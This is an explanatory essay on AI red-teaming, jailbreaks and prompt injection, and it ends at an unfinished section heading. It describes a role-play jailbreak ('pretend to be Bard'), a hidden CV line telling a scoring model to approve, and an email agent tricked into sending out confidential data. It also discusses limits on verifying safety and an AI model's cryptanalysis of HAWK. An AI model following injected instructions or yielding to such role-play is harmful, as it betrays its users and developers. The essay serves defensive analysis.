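# Red-Teaming and Security Engineering for AI Systems: What Testing Can and Cannot Establish

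## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and two ways of defending against them

AI red-teaming means attacking an AI system, by hand or with automated tools, to find out how it fails. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have widely adopted it, and governments have taken an interest. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a competition at the hacker conference DEF CON in which thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models, as Jessica Ji reported in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023), an article for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

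Security engineers design a system to prevent or contain stated harms even when an attacker defeats some of its parts. Critics in this field distrust safety claims based on red-teaming, since a failed attack may only mean that the attacker missed something. It is harder to say whether AI developers can do better by design, and the answer may differ between the two best-known attacks on language models. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce content that its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against its user's wishes.

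### How a language model reads a prompt

A language model works on one sequence of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model repeatedly computes which token is likely to come next and adds it to the sequence until the answer is complete.

A product built on such a model has to put everything into that sequence. The developer's standing instructions, such as to be polite and decline certain requests, usually go first, followed by the user's question. If the task involves a document, the software adds that too. The model has to infer where each passage came from using whatever cues the tokens carry, whereas a person who finds an order in a letter knows that it came from the letter and not from their boss.

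The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025. The statement's central point is that a model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote that there is only ever a "next token". Developers try to add the distinction by labelling passages as data, or by training models to give the developer's instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like an instruction. David C describes these measures as an overlay on a technology that lacks the concept. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence for this view from Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither prompting nor further training reliably produced a usable separation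 between data and instructions.

In a chatbot that only talks, this kind of confusion produces bad text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can send messages, change files or spend money, and the same confusion can lead to a leaked record or a bank transfer. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point from Microsoft's experience. Agents have higher privileges and access to external tools, which gives attackers more places to attack and makes a successful attack more harmful. To estimate how much more harmful, David C suggests that developers ask what would happen in the worst case if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

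### Who attacks, and who gets hurt

In McGraw and Farrow's *Interview with Gary McGraw* (2024), software security specialist Gary McGraw recalls a harmless jailbreak from the early days of ChatGPT. After the chatbot refused a request, he asked whether it knew about Bard, Google's rival chatbot at the time, and told it to pretend to be Bard. It then did what it had just refused to do.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gives the model instructions openly. The attack violates the developer's rule about what the model may produce. Nobody was harmed in McGraw's case. In a serious case, the user gets what they wanted and the victims are usually people outside the conversation, such as the targets of a crime that the model helped to plan. The consequences for a developer can also be large. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic disabled it and another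 model, Mythos 5, for all customers to comply with a directive from the US Department of Commerce. By Anthropic's account, as relayed by the security training organisation SANS, the government was concerned about a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards against finding software vulnerabilities.

David C gives an example of prompt injection from recruitment. An employer uses a language model to score whether each CV meets the requirements of a job. One candidate hides a line of text in a CV, invisible to a human reader, that tells the model to approve the application. The model reads the line with the rest of the CV and follows it. Without ever having access to the employer's system, the candidate has violated the employer's authority over its own tool. The employer asked an honest question and received a corrupted answer, which also harms the other candidates.

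Attacks can do more harm when the target is an agent. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* describes a company assistant that can read and send email and look up private company data. An attacker sends the company a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant collects confidential data and emails it out.

Researchers use these terms loosely. Narisetty and colleagues call an attack "direct" injection when it arrives in the user's own message and "indirect" when it arrives in content the agent consumes, so direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking. The narrower sense, in which injection means planted content, is more useful for thinking about defences. An attacker may well use similar wording for injection and jailbreaking, but when an agent mails out company data, a program can check whether anyone with the right to order that action did so. Narisetty and colleagues accordingly treat injection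 against agents as a matter of authorisation. When a chatbot explains how to commit a crime, the harm lies in the text itself, and someone or something has to judge what the text means. The recruitment example falls between these cases, because a wrong score is only text and involves no forbidden action.

### Ways of looking for flaws

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker make a system do something it ought to prevent. In ordinary software, it is often clear what counts as one. For example, a stranger should not be able to read the customer database. With language models, somebody has to decide what the system ought to prevent. The organisers of the 2024 competition at DEF CON chose to count behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document describing how the model and its safeguards should behave. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) recounts that the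 organisers also required participants to show that an input was statistically likely to produce the bad output, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

A threat model should define what counts, and state who the attacker is, what the attacker knows and controls, and what needs protection. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. The bank should give them lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars who slip past the building's defences, or personnel files if it fears someone who persuades an employee to open the vault. Testers given the wrong resources may find nothing and leave the bank with a false sense of security. A threat model can also cover harm that involves no malicious attacker, as in CSET's example of a chatbot that gives false legal advice to ordinary users who act on it in good faith.

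A threat model can lead to several kinds of test, and people often use their names interchangeably. A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attempt to break into a system of defined scope. Red-teaming is broader and, in its original sense, means imitating a particular adversary. The term became popular in the United States through Cold War military simulations, in which a red team played the enemy against a blue team. Cybersecurity practitioners later adopted it for teams that attack a building or network the way a real intruder would.

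A benchmark runs a fixed set of inputs through a system and usually reports an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that succeed. Benchmarks are convenient and make models easy to compare, but each is built around one threat model, and its fixed inputs cannot adapt to what the system does. A CSET review covered 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly against a model. More than half of the tools used another AI system to judge whether an answer was acceptable, and none of the documentation discussed how reliable those judgments were. A success rate from such a tool therefore depends on the judge as well as on the model and the attacks.

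All of these activities produce information about a system without changing it. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), which followed a workshop with academics, officials and companies, warns that people often hear a promise to red-team a model for safety as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. After the testing, someone still has to do the security engineering, which means repairing or redesigning what the testers broke.

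### Is AI red-teaming a branch of cybersecurity?

AI companies borrowed the term "red-teaming" from cybersecurity, and its meaning changed. At DEF CON in 2023, Ji found that "AI red-teaming" mostly meant typing prompts into a chatbot, which some experts thought was closer to stress testing than to simulating a real attack. A year later, CSET found that this narrower meaning had become largely standard. This implied that attacks on the software around the model were a separate category, which needs different expertise and a different test environment. CSET thought neither kind of test could substitute for the other.

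*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, argues that the split is a mistake because AI red-teaming is cyber red-teaming adapted to a new domain. Its systematic review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming shows how far apart the two communities are. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the stages in which a cyber team agrees terms with its host, scans the target and analyses its weak points.

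Their main argument is that attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through the model or through the software around it. They add that a system made of individually safe components can still fail because of how the components interact, and that engineers can sometimes build a secure system out of insecure components if the right controls surround them. They also accept that programmers can often fix an ordinary software flaw with a small change to the code, while many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Image classifiers, for example, have been open to subtly altered pictures for more than a decade with little progress on a remedy. But there are similar flaws elsewhere in cybersecurity, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and the insecure protocol that routes traffic across the internet. Engineers live with these flaws, make them harder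 to exploit and put other defences around them.

Sinha and colleagues describe and reject the opposing view that AI is fundamentally different from software and needs its own institutions for disclosing flaws and rewarding the people who find them. Supporters of this view fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

Which view is more persuasive probably depends on the threat. The email assistant that leaks company data is a software system with a model inside, and a tester who ignores its permissions and connections will miss much of what an attacker could use. A jailbroken chatbot fails mostly in what it writes, and a chemist or psychologist may be better able to judge that than a network specialist. Sinha and colleagues themselves recommend bringing in such experts. Cybersecurity habits are useful even for jailbreaks. Sinha and colleagues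 report criticism of jailbreak researchers for leaving their threat models implicit and for not asking whether the attacker could have found the same content through a web search.

### From penetration testing to design

People disagreed about testing before language models existed. In the 1990s Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a program that probed a network for security holes so that its owner could fix them. According to McGraw's *Beyond the Badness-ometer*, in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics over the idea of improving security by breaking into one's own site. McGraw thought that, ten years later, administrators deserved to lose their jobs if they did not scan their networks regularly.

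McGraw also explains why the method suited networks. Their parts are fairly well understood and should be set up in known ways. For example, a firewall should block certain ports, and a mail server should have the latest updates. A scanner can check both, and an administrator can quickly correct any problems. But in custom software, a test may reveal a problem deep inside the program that nobody can fix by changing a setting, and ready-made probes aren't designed around how that particular program works.

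Around 2001, several events pushed the industry to look at the software itself. Threatpost's *The Past, Present and Future of Software Security* names the first books on the subject, the Code Red and Nimda attacks, and a memo that Bill Gates sent to all Microsoft employees in January 2002, making security a key priority for the company. The CERT Coordination Center, which collects vulnerability reports, counted 4,129 in 2003, a 70 percent increase in one year.

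In *Software Security* (2004), McGraw described the prevailing approach as "penetrate and patch", in which defenders found and fixed known problems after release, often after somebody had exploited them. He wanted developers to address security at every stage. They would write down what needed protection and from whom, describe how the system should behave under attack, analyse the architecture's risks before anyone wrote code, and review the code afterwards. He still valued penetration tests for showing how software behaves in its real environment, provided that testers used the architectural analysis to decide where to look.

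Poll's *Two decades of secure software development* traces what followed. Organisations typically begin with penetration tests and then move security work to earlier stages, which practitioners call "shifting left" because process diagrams run from left to right. Poll thinks the largest gains come from going further and building protection into the programming languages and tools that everyone uses, so that a whole class of flaws disappears. The evidence for this is suggestive. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team each attribute around 70 percent of their security flaws to memory corruption, in which a program writes data where it should not. At Microsoft that share hardly moved between 2006 and 2018 despite heavy spending on training, guidelines and testing tools, though the number of flaws may have changed. Testing has not eliminated this class of flaw, but it has found many bugs. OSS-Fuzz,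 a Google project that automatically feeds malformed inputs to open-source programs, has uncovered more than 36,000 since 2016.

### The cure for SQL injection

SQL injection is the standard example of a flaw that design can eliminate. Many websites store records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a site looks up customers by surname, and a careless program pastes whatever the visitor types between quotation marks in an SQL command. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the quotation mark ends the surname early, and the database runs the rest as a command instead of treating it as data.

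One response is to filter what visitors type. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), a US government alert, calls filtering brittle and hard to enforce at scale, and notes that attackers frequently get around it. A better response is the parameterised query, in which the program first sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname. The database works out the command's structure before it receives the surname, which it then treats as a value whatever characters it contains. The defender no longer has to recognise an attack, because no surname can change the structure of the command. MySQL, a widely used database, has supported the technique since 2004.

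SQL injection persists even though its fix has been known for twenty years. Any developer can eliminate the flaw, but they have to use the fix. CISA and the FBI issued their alert after attackers exploited SQL injection in a file transfer product and affected thousands of organisations. David C writes that the flaw is now rare in websites, yet MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it second, up from third the year before. Both may be true, because the ranking does not measure how many websites contain each weakness. Poll sees no excuse for how common the flaw remains.

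### Why the cure does not carry over

Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with older attacks in which data overran a program's memory or a web page ran a visitor's text as code. In each case, one channel carries both commands and data. Engineers found structural fixes for the older attacks, but they have not yet found one for prompt injection inside the model.

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because natural language, unlike SQL, has no formal rules that separate commands from data. An SQL parser can determine whether each character belongs to a command or a value, but the same English sentence can be either, depending on context. "Please forward this to the accounts department" is an instruction when a manager says it to an assistant, but data when it appears in an email the assistant is summarising. A developer can reserve a place in the prompt for the email, but nothing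 in the model guarantees that it will treat the email's text only as data.

David C concludes that developers may never be able to fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and that the comparison is dangerous if it leads them to expect an equivalent cure. He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a component with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable" and so advises them to limit what the confusion can do. He recommends constraining the model's actions with fixed rules outside it, and he endorses a principle from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. A model reading mail from strangers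 would then have no access to tools that a stranger should not use. Researchers have built broadly similar systems that separate instructions from data outside the model. Where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

He writes that a complete fix may well never come. This is a judgment about how current models work, and it does not prove that no model could work otherwise.

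The comparison with SQL injection fails earlier for jailbreaks. The user who asked ChatGPT to play Bard was entitled to give it instructions and did so through the proper channel, so even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would have let the request through. Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's would help somewhat. But the model would still have to make a judgment that a parser cannot, which is whether the meaning of a request, perhaps an oddly worded one, brings it under the developer's rule.

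### Will there always be an attack that works?

McGraw and Tim Schulz discussed the question in 2026 on episode 157 of the Silver Bullet Security Podcast. McGraw hosts the podcast and runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a nonprofit. In May 2026 the institute's newsletter announced *No Security Meter for AI*, which is about measuring AI security. McGraw has long argued that "you cannot pen test your way to security," as he put it in a 2024 interview. Schulz founded the AI red team at the telecoms company Verizon and is now chief executive and co-founder of Starseer, which builds tools for inspecting the internals of AI models.

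McGraw said that a language model cannot tell data from control, and that security engineers have long known the two should not share a channel. He asked whether this meant some injection would always work. Schulz called himself an optimist. He did not expect anyone to solve AI security as a whole, and he predicted that researchers would discover new classes of attack. But he thought attacking a model would eventually require much more sophistication, and that jailbreaks and prompt injections in their present form have "a shelf life that's rapidly approaching". McGraw agreed about new classes of attack and repeated his question. Schulz said he agreed with him, and returned to the limited life of the current methods.

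Schulz has technical reasons for his optimism. He mentioned research at Google on moving parts of a prompt into the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which might help keep the developer's instructions separate from what users type. He also said that linear probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag a particular concept, need little compute to train and are much more effective against abuse than filters outside the model. He expects overhead to limit which defences companies adopt, and said they would reject one that added a minute to each request even if it stopped every injection. His company sells tools of the general kind he recommends, so listeners should allow for his commercial interest in that part of the argument. McGraw, for his part, has spent more than two decades urging developers to build security in from the start.

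The two men were to some extent answering different questions. McGraw asked whether a working attack exists, while Schulz mostly talked about how hard it will be to find one. Both could be right. If a working injection always exists but takes a skilled team several months to find, many businesses would accept the risk for an assistant that sorts newsletters. A bank whose agent can transfer money might not, because a single successful theft could be worth months of work to an attacker. Schulz's prediction is also easier to check, because researchers can record how much time and money a successful attack takes and see whether those amounts rise.

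## Why a failed attack does not prove that a system is secure

McGraw asked Schulz whether some attack on a language model will always work. A tester who finds a working attack has an answer for that model, but a tester who finds none does not. Critics of red-teaming build their case on this difference. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A claim that a system is secure covers every input an attacker could choose.
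2. A test tries a finite number of inputs.
3. The results on those inputs give no grounds for a conclusion about the inputs that nobody tried.
4. Testing therefore cannot establish that a system is secure.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed around 1970 that testing a program can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The problem is worse in security because attackers search for the inputs that testers missed, whereas ordinary users run into bugs by accident and may never run into a rare one.

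### What an observation can settle

Cormac Herley's *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) argues that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. A system that nobody has broken may still have a flaw that nobody has found. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, says this is because security concerns the future. If someone predicts that a thief will guess a certain password but doesn't say when, the prediction can come true but can never be proven false, because the thief could still guess it later. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not refute the prediction.

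Herley mainly criticises a different kind of claim, that a particular measure is necessary for security. Refuting it would require finding a secure system that lacks the measure, but nobody can observe that a system is secure. Security advice therefore accumulates, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but nothing can justify removing one. His example is the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and reasonably strong passwords would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi.

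This argument is awkward for critics of red-teaming too. If an engineer claims that no AI product is secure without a certain architecture, no observation could refute the claim. It is safer to claim that the architecture is enough to stop a stated attack, because a single successful attack would refute that. Mathematical proof does not remove the difficulty, since every security proof relies on assumptions about what attackers can and cannot do. Herley points out that a successful attack will expose a mistaken assumption about what attackers cannot do, but nothing will expose a mistaken assumption about what they can do.

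### Testing the premises

Whether the first premise is true depends on what the developer claims. It holds for the kind of broad claim that customers usually want to hear, such as "No email can make this assistant send out customer data," which covers every possible email. "A skilled team would need a month to find such an email" is a weaker claim, and testing can provide direct evidence for it. A threat model also narrows the claim by leaving some attackers out. But real attackers do not have to stay within the threat model, and Herley notes that a system can meet all of its design goals and still fail against an attack its designers had not considered.

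The second premise is true, but the argument also requires that the test leave some inputs out. A tester can try all 10,000 codes on a four-digit lock, but not every prompt on a language model. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, and a machine that tried a trillion per second would need more than 10²⁷ years to try them all. Models also accept prompts many thousands of times longer, and may answer the same prompt differently on different runs.

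The third premise is more doubtful, because people often draw reasonable conclusions about things they have not tried. For example, a parameterised query prevents SQL injection because the database fixes the structure of the command before any user input arrives. A tester who enters a few surnames containing quotation marks and sees them stored correctly can be confident about every other surname, because the test only has to confirm that the programmer used a parameterised query. Developers have no comparable explanation of why a language model that refuses one request will refuse the same request in different words.

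Random sampling can also support a conclusion about untried inputs, but only those drawn in the same way, and attackers do not choose theirs at random. So the premise is too strong. It holds when the tester knows only how the system responded, which suggests looking inside the system instead.

### Can a checker do better by reading the code?

Tomás Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows that no method can prove, for every safe program, that it will never misbehave, even when the code is available. Pérez-Acle, of Universidad San Sebastián in Chile, imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that decides whether each one may run. The gatekeeper can read and run the code and has no time limit, but it must back each verdict with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check.

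The first rule he considers has the form "never do X", such as never opening a safe. If a program opens the safe at step 500, anyone can verify the violation by running it for 500 steps. A gatekeeper that just watches programs run will therefore eventually catch every violator.

Confirming that a program is safe is harder. For any program Q, we can write a second program that runs Q silently and opens the safe if Q ever finishes. The second program is safe exactly when Q runs forever, so a method that could certify every safe program could also confirm that Q runs forever whenever it does. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules this out. The gatekeeper can therefore have a method that confirms every violation, but not one that confirms every case of compliance.

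Confidentiality is worse because violations, as well as compliance, can be impossible to confirm. Suppose a program receives a secret, either 0 or 1, and must publish the same thing in both cases. Compliance is impossible to certify in general for much the same reason as before. For violations, consider a program that publishes a 0 immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it runs Q first and publishes a 0 only if Q finishes. When Q runs forever, the program breaks the rule, since it publishes nothing if the secret is 1. But an observer who has seen no output so far cannot tell whether the program will never publish anything or is just slow. Some leaks are easy to prove, such as a program that prints the secret and stops, but no method can confirm all of them. Pérez-Acle proves that compliance and violations are also both impossible to confirm in general for the rule that a program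 must eventually answer every request.

He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given gatekeeper will fail to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety, of the kind this gatekeeper accepts, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the gatekeeper never certifies unsafe programs, no such certificate can exist, because the program would find it and open the safe. The program therefore searches forever and never opens the safe, so it is safe even though the gatekeeper can never certify it. The program's code is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's checking procedure.

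### A program that depends on Goldbach's conjecture

Pérez-Acle's most concrete example is Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. For example, 8 is 3 + 5. The conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote, and nobody had found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

Suppose a program goes through the even numbers in order, starting at 4, and looks for two primes that add up to each one. If it reaches a number with no such pair, it opens the safe. The program takes only a few lines, and any programmer could understand it. It will never open the safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but otherwise it eventually will.

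Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps, past the number two million, and it did nothing wrong. He also ran a similar program based on the false claim that every square number is below one million, and it opened the safe at step 1,001. Both programs would have passed a test that stopped after 1,000 steps.

A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would serve as a certificate for the first program, and the gatekeeper could then let it run. This is consistent with the theorem, which means that any method the gatekeeper uses will never give an answer for some safe programs.

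### The limits of the theorem

The theorem is about the worst case, and ordinary programs may be much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test that stopped after eight steps missed 30 percent of the unsafe ones. A 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. This is encouraging for a gatekeeper that checks random programs, but less so if the program's author is an attacker who knows how long the test lasts.

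A time limit also changes the result. If no program may run for more than an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation for an hour and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right cannot be much faster. A program could run a copy of the gatekeeper on itself, wait for the verdict and then do the opposite, so any gatekeeper that answers well before the hour is up will be wrong about that program.

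A checker could in principle work through every state that a real computer can reach, because the computer's memory is finite. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches a similar result for AI agents. If an agent can run programs, no algorithm can always predict whether it will run a dangerous one, because the halting problem applies to those programs. If the agent's context, values and running time are all limited, an algorithm can answer the question, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for any PSPACE-complete problem.

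These results apply less directly to a chatbot that writes one answer of limited length and runs no code. It always stops, so the halting problem does not arise, but it is still hard to check because there are too many possible prompts to try them all.

### Why a partial checker is enough for a designer

A gatekeeper has to admit the programs that its owner needs and refuse all the forbidden ones. It doesn't have to judge every program correctly, because it can also refuse safe programs that nobody needs. Pérez-Acle proves that such a gatekeeper is possible whenever some checkable set contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. For example, a gatekeeper could admit only programs whose code contains no instruction for opening the safe. The Goldbach program would fail this check even if the conjecture is true, but few people would need it.

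Engineers already use gatekeepers of this kind. The eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe, and rejects the rest, including some that would have done no harm. Such gatekeepers can reject many safe systems. Pérez-Acle measured how many they admit using very small systems, where an exact answer is available for comparison. His simplest check for the "never do X" rule admitted 72 percent of the safe systems with three states, but only 47 percent of those with five. For confidentiality, the share fell from 35 to 11 percent. More sophisticated checks would presumably admit more.

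Design has an advantage over testing because a tester has to take the system as it is, and for some systems further testing may never settle whether they are secure. A designer can avoid this problem by building only systems that a checker can handle. For example, the designer of an email assistant can give it a handful of permitted actions and have ordinary software check each one before it takes effect, which doesn't require a method for judging arbitrary programs.

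The designer has to describe the forbidden action in terms a machine can recognise. In Pérez-Acle's proof, that action is a single specified operation, which he acknowledges is not a model of harm. The proof fits a rule like "Never send a file to an address outside the company" fairly well, but it does not fit "Never help anyone plan a crime", because no particular operation in the computer corresponds to helping with a crime. The advantage of design is therefore clearer for prompt injection against agents than for jailbreaks.

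### Vassilev's theorem about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that any finite set of guardrails will let some adversarial prompts through. He uses "guardrails" broadly, for the policies, filters and monitoring tools that determine which prompts an AI system will act on. If he is right, no design could stop all jailbreaks, even one that refused many harmless requests.

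Vassilev's proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It begins with the set of prompts that a policy blocks. This set is infinite, because a user can always make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless words. Vassilev then takes a prompt x from the set and a number n, and considers the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

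Suppose a reliable checker could prove the statement for one of these prompts. Somebody could then write a program that searches through all possible prompts and proofs until it finds such a proof, and then outputs the prompt. The program needs only some fixed code and the number n, which takes up about log₂ n bits. If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that the checker proved no program of that length can output. This is a contradiction, so a reliable checker can never prove the statement.

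The reasoning up to this point is essentially Chaitin's, but Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from it. The statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of the programs that output x, not about whether x is harmful or whether a guardrail will stop it. In the proof, x comes from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks, so the checker's failure does not let any prompt past the policy.

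A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a simple counterexample. Vassilev's proof applies to this one-rule guardrail as it does to any other, since there are still prompts for which the checker cannot prove the statement about program length. Yet nobody can jailbreak the system behind it. The guardrail is useless, but a theorem about all guardrails has to cover useless ones too. A less extreme example is a help service that accepts only questions from an approved list and returns answers a person wrote in advance.

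Vassilev's version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt, has another problem. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. He counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker cannot prove the statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot prove, and this case does not provide one.

Vassilev may still be right about the guardrails that companies actually use. These have to let through a wide range of useful requests, and he gives good examples of how ambiguous language makes those requests hard to tell from harmful ones. A question about how people break bank encryption might come from a historian, a student or a thief. But this argument rests on experience with language and filters, not on Gödel's theorem. His practical advice, to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and update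 the guardrails against them, does not depend on the theorem either.

### Why cryptographers trust what they cannot break

Cryptographers regularly draw conclusions from failed attacks, which is a serious objection to the third premise. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001, protects much of the world's data, although nobody has proved that it is secure. People trust it largely because experts have attacked it for 25 years and the best published attacks of practical interest still work only on weakened versions. This trust would be irrational if failed attacks justified no conclusions.

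The HAWK digital signature scheme shows how far such trust should go. A digital signature scheme lets a recipient check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's designers published it in 2022 and entered it in a NIST competition for schemes that could withstand attacks by quantum computers. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) that HAWK had reached the third round.

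On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious attack on the signature scheme HAWK. Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, with roughly $100,000 in computing charges. By Anthropic's account, the scheme had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The researcher supervising the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to a timeline in Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page confirms the withdrawal.

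HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The public key describes a lattice in a way that hides its simple structure, and an attacker who recovers that structure can forge signatures. Claude found a way to compute a hidden symmetry of the lattice from the public key, which greatly reduces the number of dimensions the attacker has to search. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, gives the details. For the HAWK-512 version, the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about four trillion. For HAWK-1024, it fell from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸².

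Both figures are still far beyond what any computer can do. But the work needed to break HAWK-256, a smaller version that the designers provided as a challenge, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, and Straznickas and Weis recovered a secret key in a few hours on one server. This is an example of Herley's asymmetry, because anyone can run the code and confirm the weakness. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack did no damage. The designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the size of the keys, but that would have made HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction.

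### How close the reviewers had come

The experts had been looking in the right area. In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles proved in *HAWK* that anyone who knew a symmetry of this kind could roughly halve the scheme's security, measured in bits. Pulles was one of HAWK's designers. They wrote that their work "does not affect the security of HAWK", which was reasonable at the time because no attacker was known to be able to find such a symmetry. In its May 2026 report, NIST encouraged further analysis of the underlying problem, while noting that earlier techniques did not appear to apply to it.

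The missing step, found fourteen months after van Gent and Pulles's paper, needed no fundamentally new mathematics, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog. Saarinen agrees that HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients. The flaw had survived because nobody had combined them in the right way.

On 25 June of the same summer, four researchers proposed an attack that would have broken HAWK much more thoroughly if four unproved assumptions had held. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with the help of AI models. The part he was testing succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials in dimension 8 and in none of 51 in dimension 16. He traced the problem to one of the assumptions and published his findings on 5 July. His findings were correct, but anyone who took them as evidence that HAWK was secure would have been proved wrong about three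 weeks later.

Anthropic had a similar experience with AES. In its first runs, the model found no improved attack and concluded that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher told it to look for new ideas, and repeated the message several times when it drifted towards easier goals. It then found an attack on a weakened version of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten, that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The early runs had failed partly because of how the model approached the task. Even the improved attack is far from practical, and full AES remains unbroken.

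### What survives of the third premise

The defeat of HAWK does not show that cryptographers are wrong to learn from failed attacks. They had not yet adopted HAWK, and NIST runs its competitions in several rounds because surviving the first few is only weak evidence of security. An attack that took an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition. AES has a much longer record of attempted attacks, which now includes one by the kind of AI model that defeated HAWK. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* gives another reason to trust AES, which is that ciphers like it scramble data in deliberately messy ways, whereas public-key schemes like HAWK need a neat mathematical structure that an attacker may learn to exploit. Too few people have studied those structures for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

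The third premise should therefore be weaker. Failed attacks are some evidence that a system is secure, and stronger evidence when the attackers were capable, tried many approaches and had plenty of time. But they never prove it, and the evidence can lose much of its value when a better attacker comes along. Two years of human review seemed like respectable evidence that HAWK was secure until a model could do the same search in 60 hours. With the weaker premise, we can still conclude that testing cannot prove a system secure, but not that it provides no evidence.

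A failed attack on a language model is usually weaker evidence of security than a failed attack on AES. AES has not changed since 2001, so every failed attack adds to the evidence about the same cipher. Developers replace or retrain their language models within months, and it is hard to know how much of the earlier evidence applies to the new model. Defences for language models have also looked strong in published tests until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

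Cryptographers can also measure how close they are to breaking a cipher. An attack on seven of AES's ten rounds leaves a margin of three, and researchers can track whether that margin shrinks over the years. Chatbot refusals have no agreed equivalent. A red team that fails to jailbreak a model may have been far from succeeding, or may have needed only to reword a prompt.

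## What repeated testing can estimate and what it costs

Failed attacks are some evidence that a system is secure, and statisticians can estimate how strong that evidence is. The estimate depends on an assumption about where future inputs come from, which is reasonable for ordinary users but not for attackers.

### The rule of three

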